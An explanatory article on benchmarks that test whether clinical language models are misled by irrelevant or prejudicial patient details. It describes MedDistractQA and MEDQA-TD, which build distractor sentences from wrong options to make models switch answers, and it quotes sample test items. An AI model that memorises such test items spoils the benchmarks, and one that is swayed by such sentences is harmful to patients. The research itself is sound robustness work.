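# Testing whether clinical AI ignores irrelevant and prejudicial patient details

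## Why irrelevant patient details matter to clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that reads information about a patient and produces a diagnosis, a recommendation, a summary or a reply. Most recent systems run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer written questions, or on vision-language models, which also take images. These models usually receive more information than the medical decision requires, including remarks about relatives, small talk, old notes, and the patient's job and turns of phrase. A stray remark can lead the model to the wrong diagnosis. A prejudicial detail, meaning a fact or wording about who the patient is, can lead to worse care without any medical reason. Researchers study both effects in much the same way, by changing the detail, keeping the rest of the case fixed and checking whether the answer changes.

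### How surplus detail reaches a model

Doctors in the United States use AI mainly for reading and paperwork. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of the doctors who answered the question on use had brought at least one AI application into their practice. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%. Chart summaries and visit documentation were each at 28%, draft replies to patients' messages at 19%, and help with diagnosis at 17%. Even when AI isn't used for diagnosis, its summaries and draft notes shape what the next clinician reads, and a misplaced emphasis in them can affect a decision.

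Visit notes are increasingly produced by digital scribes, which record the conversation between doctor and patient and summarize it, leaving out most of what was said. *Identifying relevant information in medical conversations to summarize a clinician-patient encounter* (Quiroz, Laranjo and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of the conversation a note needs. Two researchers with medical degrees read transcripts of 44 general-practice consultations in Sydney and highlighted the words they would need to write the note. They marked 9.1% of the words on average, and less than 20% in every consultation. They also left out nearly three quarters of the medical terms, so a medical term is a poor sign that the passage around it matters. The sample is small (seven doctors at one clinic), the two readers agreed only moderately, and some of the unmarked talk may have been repetition. Even so, the proportion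 of words needed is far lower than in an exam question.

Irrelevant details that a scribe fails to discard go into the record, and clinicians repeat them when they copy earlier notes into new ones. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) lists duplicated text, transcription errors and speech-recognition artefacts among the kinds of record noise that its experiments leave out.

Irrelevant details can also reach a model through retrieval, which automatically adds text from records or reference works to the model's input. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) used a search system to fetch 25 textbook paragraphs for each medical exam question in a set. Two doctors checked the text retrieved for 100 of the US questions and found nothing useful for 68 of them. The system matched words, and a long case shares words with many paragraphs about other diseases.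 Keyword search of this kind is dated, but any retrieval system will sometimes fetch a passage that shares the case's vocabulary and has no bearing on the patient.

Patients write about their symptoms alongside their work, family and worries, and many now send these messages straight to a chatbot, with no clinician to filter out irrelevant details. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of doctors thought that most of their patients were probably using AI.

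### The aunt's remark

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedDistractQA, a set of test questions made by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of many exam-style vignettes, which are short written patient cases. In one vignette, a 46-year-old man is found on the floor in front of his apartment. He is drowsy but responds when roused. He smells of alcohol, slurs his speech, walks unsteadily and has weak tendon reflexes. His pulse, breathing, blood pressure, pupils and heart tracing are normal, and his blood alcohol is 0.04%. In the added sentence, his aunt mentions that a friend of hers often carries candy in her bag because she gets low blood sugar. The model must choose the most likely cause of the man's symptoms from hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), alcohol, cannabis and benzodiazepines (a class of sedative drugs).

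GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, answered hypoglycaemia. In its written reasoning it gave two grounds, the low alcohol level and the candy.

Without the remark, benzodiazepines are the best of the four options. The medical textbook Empendium lists slurred speech, unsteady gait, somnolence and weak reflexes among the signs of benzodiazepine poisoning, and BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, gives drowsiness with unremarkable vital signs as a key to the diagnosis. Alcohol can cause much the same signs, and the man has plainly been drinking. But state laws typically set intoxication at 80 to 100 mg/dL (0.08% to 0.10%), according to emDocs' *EM@3AM*, and his level is half the lower figure. The fit with benzodiazepines is imperfect, since Empendium also lists pinpoint pupils and low blood pressure, and he has neither.

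Hypoglycaemia is a fair thing to suspect in any drowsy patient. A blood glucose measurement would settle it, and the vignette gives none. A careful doctor might therefore want to rule it out, with or without the aunt. What her remark cannot do is make it more likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why:

odds after the remark = odds before × (chance of hearing the remark if he has hypoglycaemia ÷ chance of hearing it if he has taken benzodiazepines)

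The friend is not a blood relative of the patient, and nothing suggests that she shared a meal, a medicine or anything else with him. She would carry candy whatever had caused his collapse, so the two chances are equal, their ratio is 1, and the odds don't change. GPT-4o in effect answered as though the aunt had said that her nephew carries candy for low blood sugar, which would have been important evidence, with a ratio well above 1.

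A single wrong answer is little evidence of how often irrelevant details mislead a model, but Vishwanath and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 17.9 percentage points across the models they tested.

### MedQA and its tidy cases

Vishwanath and colleagues altered questions from MedQA, a collection that Jin and colleagues published in 2020. Developers have since routinely used it to show what a model knows about medicine. The English part has 12,723 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, drawn from real and mock exams, with 1,273 set aside for testing. Each question has four options, one of them correct. Of 100 questions that Jin and colleagues sampled, 98 described a patient and then asked for something like the diagnosis, the best treatment or the underlying mechanism.

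In 2020 the best system scored 36.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. In 2026 Hong and colleagues recorded 91.4% for GPT-OSS-120B when it reasoned before answering. This model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, and is not among the strongest now available.

A score like that is good evidence of medical knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the model can tell a useful sentence from a useless one, because the questions rarely require it. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further and write that MedQA contains only medically relevant sentences. That is a little too strong, because one of the sample questions that Jin and colleagues print describes a young man with painful urination whose mother has rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease. The right answer is chlamydia, and the wrong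 options include lupus, another autoimmune disease. Exam writers do include misleading details, but these are facts about the patient or his family that a doctor might well record, unlike the candy in a stranger's bag.

Exam conventions also matter here, because the writer of an exam question chooses every sentence for a purpose, and a candidate does well to treat each one as a possible clue. GPT-4o appears to have done this on another of the altered questions, about a six-year-old boy with red, cloudy urine and an infection. The added sentence was a joke about a mystery novel with a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. The model called the joke a hint and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, though it also noted that such a virus does not typically cause urinary infections. The model plausibly made this error because it kept to the rules of the exam after the testers had broken them,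 and one can object to marking it down for that. But this does not justify using the model in a clinic, where nobody has chosen the sentences and a patient's joke is not a clue.

A model that weighs evidence and a model that treats every medical word as a clue can earn the same score on unaltered questions. A tester has to add irrelevant details to the questions to tell the two apart.

### Earlier work on images and arithmetic

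A version of this problem appeared earlier in medical imaging. Vishwanath and colleagues cite a 2018 study by John Zech and others, which tested a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays on images from hospitals that had not supplied its training data. The detector's performance varied from hospital to hospital. An X-ray image carries traces of where it was taken and on what machine. Pneumonia is more common in some hospitals than in others, and among patients too ill to leave their beds, whom staff X-ray with portable equipment. A network can therefore score well by recognising the hospital or the scanner and relying less on the lungs. Unlike the aunt's remark, this shortcut does predict disease in the training data, but it fails when the network is used elsewhere.

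Researchers have deliberately added irrelevant sentences to text since at least 2017, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang did it to test reading-comprehension systems. The study that later medical work cites most directly is *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), in which Shi, Chen and colleagues inserted one irrelevant sentence into each of 100 school mathematics problems that the models of the day could mostly solve. In a typical problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the model has to work out Jessica's age. The inserted sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

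OpenAI's Codex model, prompted to work step by step, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic, and it also did worse when the sentence mentioned someone connected with a character in the problem. The sentences that lowered accuracy most were those that seemed relevant, which is also why the candy remark is effective. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also lowered the scores of some children and even adults.

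Models much newer than Codex still have this weakness. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems with precisely controlled amounts of irrelevant material. They found that this material affected both the steps the models chose and their arithmetic.

Shi and colleagues also found that Codex solved only 6% of the problems no matter which sentence they added. This measure is strict, since each problem had about 40 versions on average and one wrong answer counted as failure. But it shows how much instability an average can hide, and tests of clinical AI need measures that reveal it.

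### Counting changed answers

A perturbation is any controlled change made to a case for a test, such as an added sentence, a typing error or a swapped name. A distractor is an added detail that should not change the correct answer. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one case that differ in a single detail, such as the drowsy man's vignette with and without the aunt's sentence.

Three measures recur in the literature:

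- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered cases that the model answers correctly.
- The flip rate is the share of cases whose answer changes between the two versions, in whatever direction.
- The negative flip rate is the share of answers correct on the clean case that become wrong after the change. Some papers call it the attack success rate.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, first clean and then with a distractor in each.

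| Cases | Clean version | With distractor | Flip? | Negative flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | no | no |
| 5–7 | right | wrong | yes | yes |
| 8–9 | wrong | right | yes | no |
| 10 | wrong | a different wrong option | yes | no |

Clean accuracy is 7 out of 10, and accuracy with the distractors is 6 out of 10. Six of the ten answers changed, a flip rate of 60%, and three of the seven correct answers were lost, a negative flip rate of 43%. Accuracy fell by only one question because two wrong answers became correct, and accuracy records only the difference between losses and gains. A reader who saw only the two accuracy figures would miss most of these changes.

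The negative flip rate comes closest to measuring harm, since it counts patients whom the model gets right without the distractor and wrong with it. It has to be read alongside clean accuracy, because a model that answers "A" to everything never flips but is useless. Many models also sometimes change their answer when the identical prompt is run again, so not every flip is caused by the distractor. The rate of these changes, called the noise floor, has to be known before flips can be attributed to the distractor.

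Cases 8 and 9 raise the model's accuracy score, but the added sentence contained no evidence to justify the changed answer. Hong and colleagues tested this directly with four open-weight models, using added sentences that pointed to the correct option. Average accuracy was 78.5% when the models had access to the sentence and 65.0% when the researchers blocked it. The same sentence would mislead the model about a patient with a different illness.

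## Deciding which details a model should ignore

Before testers add a detail to a case, they have to decide whether it should change the model's answer. If they wait until they see the results, they can explain away almost any changed answer, because a doctor with some imagination can find a medical reason why almost any detail matters. The decision is mostly a medical judgement, but it can follow a precise rule.

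### A formal rule

A detail is irrelevant to a decision if, given everything else in the case, it leaves the probability of each diagnosis and the benefit of each treatment unchanged. Write *c* for the rest of the case and *e* for the detail. Then *e* is irrelevant when

P(*d* given *c* and *e*) = P(*d* given *c*) for every diagnosis *d*, and

B(*t* given *c* and *e*) = B(*t* given *c*) for every treatment *t*,

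where P is the probability and B is the expected benefit minus the expected harm.

The condition on diagnoses depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of chances in Bayes' rule. For the drowsy man whose aunt mentioned candy, suppose the probability of hypoglycaemia is 20% (an invented figure) based on the rest of the vignette. The odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. The aunt's remark has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 20%. Suppose instead that a housemate with diabetes says one of his insulin pens is missing. If this report is three times as likely when the man has hypoglycaemia as when he doesn't, the odds rise to 0.75 and the probability to 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%. The real ratio could well be higher.

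Facts about people other than the patient can be medically relevant. Doctors routinely ask about illness in the household, a partner's infections and relatives' inherited diseases. Yet test builders sometimes treat such facts as safe to add. Under the instructions in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), a distracting sentence "must NOT directly involve the patients themselves". In one of the sample sentences, the patient's niece mentions that a classmate's father has a staph infection. Staph spreads by contact, so if the patient has an abscess and looks after the niece, this detail makes staph a slightly more likely cause. Many facts about the patient, such as a star sign, have no medical use.

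The condition on treatments covers details that barely affect the diagnosis but change the treatment. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) uses an exam question about a 50 kg man with a suspected clot in the lung who needs a first dose of the blood thinner heparin. The question gives a distribution volume of 60 mL per kilogram and a target of 0.5 units per mL, so the dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. At 100 kg it would be 3,000 units. Weight is little help in judging whether the man has a clot, but a model that ignored it could give a 100 kg patient half the dose he needs.

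Whether a detail is relevant also depends on everything else in the case. The smell of alcohol on the drowsy man is evidence of drinking until his blood alcohol level comes back, and after that it adds almost nothing. Grapefruit juice is irrelevant to most prescriptions, but it matters for a patient taking the cholesterol drug simvastatin because it raises the drug's level in the blood.

Taken strictly, the rule would make nearly every detail relevant, since few have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. But a ratio of 1.1 raises a probability of 20% only to 21.6%, which changes a decision only if the choice was already close. A test can therefore treat a detail as irrelevant if no plausible ratio for it would change the right answer. Testers should leave out details that don't meet this standard.

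Testers can't look up a likelihood ratio for a detail such as a remark about candy, so they rely on judgement. Vishwanath and colleagues had GPT-4o write their distractors and told it to make them clinically irrelevant. Hong and colleagues also had a model write distractors, then had two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology independently review 100 of the altered questions. The reviewers judged whether the added sentence changed the correct option, and whether a clinician would use it as evidence. The second question is stricter, because a sentence can shift the probabilities without changing which option is best. Neither reviewer answered yes to either question, but on the second, one answered "possibly" once and the other did so four times. This is good evidence that the distractors are irrelevant, although practising clinicians might find more uses for them.

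### Four kinds of detail

Four questions, taken in order, will sort most details:

1. Which decision is the model making? A detail can matter for one decision and not for another.
2. Could the detail be a false claim that would change the decision if it were true? Then the model has to check it.
3. Given the rest of the case, does the detail change the probability of a diagnosis or the benefit of a treatment? If not, it is noise for this decision.
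4. If it seems to, does the evidence come from patients' health or only from the care they received? A detail that predicts only past care should not change the estimate of what a patient needs.

| Kind of detail | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The candy in a stranger's bag | Give the same answer |
| Relevant to a different decision | Homelessness, when reading a heart tracing (ECG) | Give the same reading, and use the fact when planning discharge |
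| Predicts past care but not need | A neighbourhood where people seldom get to see a doctor | Give the same estimate of need |
| False claim | An invented rule that normal pupils exclude benzodiazepine poisoning | Check the claim and reject it |

The tester has to name the decision precisely because a detail such as homelessness can be irrelevant to one decision and relevant to another. Whether an ECG is abnormal doesn't depend on where the patient sleeps. But a discharge plan that requires a refrigerator for medicines or a clean room for changing dressings will fail a patient who has neither. Homelessness can also help explain why an ECG is abnormal. Severe cold produces a characteristic extra wave on the tracing, and a night outdoors is good evidence for that cause.

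False claims need separate treatment because they would be relevant if they were true. Hong and colleagues exclude invented rules, altered numbers and misleading guideline statements from their method for suppressing distractors because these call for fact-checking. A model that ignored all statements about guidelines would resist the false ones but also miss a real change in practice.

### When records measure care instead of need

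Checking whether a detail predicts the outcome in past records can be a badly misleading way to judge its relevance when the records show the care patients received and not the care they needed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The program calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race as an input.

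The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and bias in patients' dealings with doctors. The score therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted their costs accurately. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then ran a simulation in which sicker Black patients below the cut-off replaced healthier White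 patients above it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Using these data to test whether race is relevant would give a misleading answer. Race predicts cost because a Black patient will probably cost less than an equally ill White patient, but that is no reason to think the Black patient needs less help. The formal rule works only if its probabilities and benefits refer to patients' health.

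Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the bias, which came from the outcome the model was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models, again without race, and looked at the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile of risk. This group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

Sometimes developers have only a biased outcome to work with. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that dropping an input then improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other inputs held fixed, that input is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. (The proof concerns mean squared error and assumes that the prediction is linear in that input.) Poor access to care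 plausibly meets this condition. Of two patients with the same past spending, the one who struggles to get appointments is probably sicker, because a patient who gets less care for the same illness has to be more ill to reach the same spending. But that patient will probably spend less next year.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data. They trained two models to predict future costs, one on 150 inputs and the other on the 128 that remained after removing demographics and past costs. The smaller model identified more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme, and selected more Black patients. This approach is difficult in practice because developers have to know, or assume, how an input relates to the true outcome, which is usually missing from the records. If the errors in the records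 are random, more inputs generally help.

Test answers taken from records have the same weakness. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that even recorded diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgement, social context and scarce resources. If doctors undertreated pain in one group, and testers use those doctors' prescriptions as the right answers, a model that repeats the undertreatment will score higher than one that corrects it.

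### Noise failures and bias

A noise failure occurs when a meaningless detail changes the model's answer, and it can happen with any patient. A model acts on bias when it systematically changes care based on who the patient is. To tell the two apart, a tester has to look at the direction of the changes as well as their number.

Suppose testers give two models the same 100 cases and change only the patient's name, from one common in group A to one common in group B. The first model changes 12 answers, six towards more urgent care and six towards less. The second changes six, all towards less urgent care. The first model has twice the flip rate and is less reliable for everybody, but it treats neither group worse than the other. The second is more consistent but treats group B worse, provided a statistical test rules out chance.

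One detail can cause both failures. If a chest pain case mentions that the patient lives in a shelter, some of the model's answers may change in either direction merely because the text is different, and the model may also order fewer diagnostic tests on average. A model can also have one failure without the other. It might ignore every joke about mystery novels but still recommend less care for homeless patients, or treat all names alike but still be misled by the jokes.

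Noise can also harm some groups more than others. If typing errors disrupt a model's answers, people writing in a second language may get more wrong answers because they make more errors, even if the model responds to nothing else about them. Correcting the errors would help these patients, but not patients whom the model treats worse because of their names.

To detect bias, testers first have to decide whether a patient characteristic should matter. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes, across 44 specialties, in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnostic pathway. They asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses in a male and a female version of each vignette. At the middle of three randomness settings, between 58% and 78% of the paired lists differed in at least one diagnosis,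 depending on the model.

Some of that difference is probably noise. When Tsintsiper and colleagues increased the randomness of GPT-4o mini's output, the overlap between its male and female lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 means the same five diagnoses. Attributing the rest to sex would require knowing how much two lists for the same sex differ. The sorting is also open to question, because two patients can need the same tests without having the same probability of each diagnosis. A doctor may order identical blood tests for a man and a woman with painful joints and still think lupus likelier in the woman, because it is much more common in women. Under the formal rule, a model that lists lupus only for the woman may be right.

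### Sex, age and ancestry

A patient's sex and age should affect many diagnoses. Sudden pain low in the abdomen may mean an ectopic pregnancy in a woman of 25, but not in a man of 25 or a woman of 80. Chest pain is more likely to come from the heart at 70 than at 20. But sex is irrelevant to many other questions. In one test, Purkayastha and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to make a small change to a case, evidently of Crohn's disease (a bowel inflammation), so that a different biopsy finding would be correct. The model changed the patient from a man to a woman, which did not change the correct answer.

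Even when a difference is real, records can exaggerate it. Men tend to have heart attacks at younger ages than women, but doctors also recognise heart disease later in women, as Tsintsiper and colleagues note. A model that learns from recorded diagnoses will reflect both. To judge whether its answer changes too much with the patient's sex, testers need an independent estimate of how far the probability should move.

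A patient's ancestry affects the probability that sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder of the red blood cells, explains their anaemia and bone pain. The gene is common in populations from regions with a long history of malaria, including much of sub-Saharan Africa and parts of the Mediterranean, the Middle East and India. Race is a cruder clue, and a doctor who thinks of sickle cell disease as a disease of Black people may miss it in a patient from Greece or India. Once a blood test for the abnormal haemoglobin has confirmed or ruled out the disease, neither race nor ancestry adds anything to the diagnosis.

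### Race in kidney-function equations

Experts disagree more sharply about whether estimates of kidney function should account for race. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as filtration falls. At the same measured GFR, Black Americans have higher creatinine on average than other Americans. The standard equations therefore raised the estimate for Black patients, by 21.2% in a 1999 version and 15.9% in a 2009 version (Williams, 2023, *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*).

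The adjustment mattered most near treatment thresholds. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that US patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their GFR falls below 20 (in millilitres per minute, standardised for body size). At a creatinine level that put a White patient's GFR at 18, the 2009 equation put a Black patient of the same age and sex at 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, just too high to qualify. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, a study of Black patients with kidney disease, found that the adjustment raised their estimates by 4.8 on average. Without it, they would have reached the threshold a median of 1.9 years sooner.

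In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which compared 26 ways of estimating GFR. Its final report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (2021), recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt an equation refitted without race. The task force argued that the equation's developers had used diverse data, that its possible harms did not fall disproportionately on any one group, and that every laboratory could start using it at once. Transplant programmes have had to use it since July 2022, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*.

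Supporters of the change argue that race is a social category with no standard definition, and that a yes-or-no field doesn't fit people of mixed descent. The American Society of Transplantation welcomed the new equation because it considers race a social construct, not a biological one. Williams replies that a variable doesn't have to be biological to improve a prediction, and that race did improve this one. Williams says creatinine rises with the proportion of African ancestry, probably because of greater average muscle mass, but many critics of the old equation reject that explanation.

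Williams also objects to the way the new equation redistributes the errors:

| Average error in estimated GFR | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

On these figures, the error for Black patients is about as large as before but in the opposite direction, and the error for everyone else has grown. Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease and 434,000 Black adults would gain one. The evidence on accuracy is mixed, however. The study of Black patients found that the race adjustment made estimates agree less well with measured GFR, especially near the transplant threshold, but an earlier study of the same cohort found that it made them agree better.

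A lower estimate of kidney function can bring a patient earlier referral and a place on the transplant list, but *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* points out that it can also stop someone from donating a kidney or rule out drugs used in some scans.

The formal rule clarifies part of this dispute. When creatinine is the only blood marker measured, race carries some information about GFR in the US population. When the laboratory also measures a second marker, cystatin C, race may add little, since *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* reports that estimates based on cystatin C do not depend on race or ancestry. The task force also recommended wider use of the cystatin C test, which is more expensive and less widely available. If Williams is right about muscle mass, race is only a rough stand-in for something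 that doctors could measure. This would explain why the old adjustment works poorly in several African populations, whose members tend to have less muscle than Black Americans.

When doctors have only a creatinine measurement, the rule isn't enough to choose between the equations, because the choice also depends on which errors are worse and who should bear them. Testers should follow current guidance and say so. In the United States, changing a patient's race should no longer change the estimated GFR, and a model that still applies the old adjustment is out of date.

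### Ignoring a detail that matters

A model that never changed its answer would pass every test made only of distractors, but it would also overlook relevant details, such as a housemate's missing insulin. Testers can catch this error by pairing each distractor with a similar sentence that should change the answer or at least prompt another medical test.

Purkayastha and colleagues tested both abilities in six models, using 150 MedQA questions. In one test, each model had to make a small, realistic change to a case that would make a chosen wrong option correct, as the change of weight did in the heparin question. The models succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%). In the other test, the researchers put a description of race and sex in front of each question, and 20.3% of the answers changed. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, did best on both tests, succeeding in 63.3% of its attempts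 and changing 16.0% of its answers.

Both results need some caution. Inventing a decisive change is harder than responding to one, and badly formatted replies counted as failures. The added descriptions also gave an age of 45 whenever the question did not open with one, even for a case about a newborn, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable.

Attempts to make a model ignore distractors can cause the same error. Hong and colleagues switched off selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in four models. Average accuracy with misleading sentences rose from 40.8% to 58.8%. But with sentences that pointed to the correct option, accuracy fell to 32.9%, about half the models' accuracy when the researchers blocked the sentence completely. The models avoided whatever the sentence suggested instead of learning to judge its relevance,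 so they might well reject a genuine clue too.

Removing race from a calculation can also do harm if nobody adjusts the rest. Deleting the race term from the older kidney equations without refitting them makes them underestimate GFR in Black adults by more, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*. Ignoring skin colour can cause similar harm with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen by shining light through the skin and tend to read too high in patients with dark skin. A model that ignored skin colour would treat two patients with the same reading identically, and could miss a dangerous lack of oxygen in the one with darker skin.

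## Adding irrelevant sentences to medical questions

How much an irrelevant sentence lowers a model's accuracy depends heavily on the sentence's content. A remark about the weather may have no effect, but one that happens to name a wrong option can lead the model to answer incorrectly. The best-known tests therefore use sentences based on the wrong options.

### Building a distractor from a wrong option

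Vishwanath and colleagues built MedDistractQA, which they released in April 2025, in four steps:

1. Pick one of the wrong options of a MedQA question at random and take a medical term from it, such as a disease or a procedure.
2. Have GPT-4o write a short, natural-sounding sentence that contains the term but has no clinical value.
3. Insert the sentence into the vignette and leave the rest of the question and its options alone.
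4. Give a model both versions with the same instructions and compare its answers.

The sentences come in two forms. A nonliteral distractor uses the medical term in a nonmedical sense, as in a remark that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. A bystander distractor attributes the condition to someone else, such as a relative, a stranger or a pet. Examples are an aunt's fish that had a heart attack and the remark about candy in the case of the drowsy man.

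The case of the boy with red urine shows why the term in the added sentence comes from a wrong option. The question asks what kind of virus would explain his symptoms, and the likely one is adenovirus, which can make a child's bladder bleed. Adenovirus has no envelope and carries linear, double-stranded DNA, which matches option D. Option A is identical except that the DNA is single-stranded, so a joke about single-stranded DNA pointed to that wrong answer. GPT-4o treated the joke as a "crucial" hint, even though it had written the joke itself.

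### How much accuracy the models lost

The nonliteral distractors lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and the bystander distractors by 1.3 to 17.9. The averages differ sharply between types of model:

| Type of model | Models tested | Average loss, nonliteral | Average loss, bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 8 | 3.8 points | 3.7 points |
| General open-weight | 18 | 10.9 points | 10.6 points |
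| Medical open-weight | 3 | 10.0 points | 9.0 points |

OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both reason at length before answering, were in the most robust model families. They were among the strongest models of early 2025 and are now several generations old.

Medical training gave no clear protection. Three medical models are too few to settle the matter, but two of them were built from the same general model, Llama-3-8B, which allows a cleaner comparison. Meerkat lost significantly less accuracy than Llama-3-8B. UltraMedical seemed to lose slightly more, though the difference could be chance. The details of the training evidently matter more than whether the material was medical. Hong and colleagues later ran MedDistractQA on nine open-weight models, with similar results. Two medical models, MedGemma 27B and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, lost 8.1 and 9.1 points, and the general models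 lost between 7.2 and 13.1.

Accuracy fell by 10.1 points on questions about diagnosis and on questions about scientific facts, but rose by 2.2 points on legal and ethical questions. The rise is probably due to chance. The options in an ethics question tend to be courses of action, such as telling the family or respecting a refusal, so a stray disease name does little to steer a model toward one of them.

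The same group repeated the experiment in neurosurgery. In *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) gave 28 models 2,904 questions of the kind neurosurgeons use to prepare for their board examination. With distractors added, proprietary models lost 1.4 to 6.7 points and general open-weight models lost 5.6 to 20.4. One model that had passed on the clean questions fell below the pass mark. The effect therefore persists on harder, more specialised questions, but the experiment used only one style of distractor, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of irrelevant detail.

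### Can the best models filter?

Vishwanath and colleagues conclude from these results that LLMs "natively lack the logical mechanisms" to tell relevant clinical information from irrelevant. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures, because a model with no such ability should have followed the distractors far more often than o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

But the small losses don't prove that these models are good at filtering out irrelevant details. A model can keep the right answer because it identifies the extra sentence as irrelevant, or because it has learned the medicine so well that one misleading sentence doesn't change its answer. Hong and colleagues have evidence that the second effect is large. They took questions that two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, had answered correctly without a distractor, and sorted them by how strongly each model had favoured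 the correct option over the one the distractor supported. With the distractor added, 57% to 78% of answers switched to that wrong option in the quarter of questions with the weakest preferences, compared with 10% to 25% in the quarter with the strongest.

A model with fewer close calls will therefore lose less accuracy, even if it is no better at recognizing irrelevant details. This would explain why clean accuracy predicted robustness in MedDistractQA (correlations of 0.76 for nonliteral distractors and 0.70 for bystander ones) and in the neurosurgery test (a rank correlation of −0.66 between clean accuracy and loss). Vishwanath and colleagues also allow for this explanation, writing that the advantage of proprietary models may come from better baseline performance and that only further controlled experiments could establish the cause.

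MedQA has also become so easy that it no longer distinguishes the best models. On the archived *MedQA leaderboard* from Vals AI, a testing company, the top twelve models all scored between 95.4% and 96.5%. Few of these questions are still close calls for such models, but many decisions in a clinic will be, because the evidence there is often incomplete. Even the smallest loss in MedDistractQA, 1.3 percentage points, would increase the errors of a model scoring 96% by a third, from 4.0% to 5.3% of the questions.

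The claim about missing mechanisms is also doubtful for weaker models. Hong and colleagues examined the internal representations of four of them and found that the distractor was usually represented as the sentence that fitted the case least, even in questions where it had misled the model. These models seem to contain the information they need but fail to use it. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that models filter out irrelevant sentences unreliably, and that weaker models are much less reliable than stronger ones.

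### MEDQA-TD and the most harmful sentence

A distractor built from a randomly chosen wrong option may point to an answer the model was never likely to choose. In October 2026 Hong and colleagues published a harder set, MEDQA-TD (short for "targeted distractors"). It uses the same 1,273 MedQA test questions and the same two forms of distractor, but adds a search for the most damaging sentence.

For each question and each form, GPT-OSS-120B writes eight candidate sentences for every wrong option, or 24 in all. It then states which options each sentence brings to mind, without trying to solve the case. It does this twice, with the options in normal and in reverse order, because models sometimes favour an option for its position. A candidate is discarded if it points to the correct option, or to none, or only to a wrong option other than the intended one. GPT-OSS-120B then answers the question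 with each remaining candidate in place, and the researchers read off the probability that it assigns to every option. They keep the pair

(*c*\*, *o*\*) = arg max [*p*ₒ(*c*) − *p*₉(*c*)],

where *c* is a candidate sentence, *o* is any wrong option, *g* (written as a subscript 9 here) is the correct option, and *p* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives an option when the sentence is present. In words, they choose the sentence that makes the model prefer some wrong option to the correct one by the widest margin.

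Suppose three candidates survive for one question (the figures are invented):

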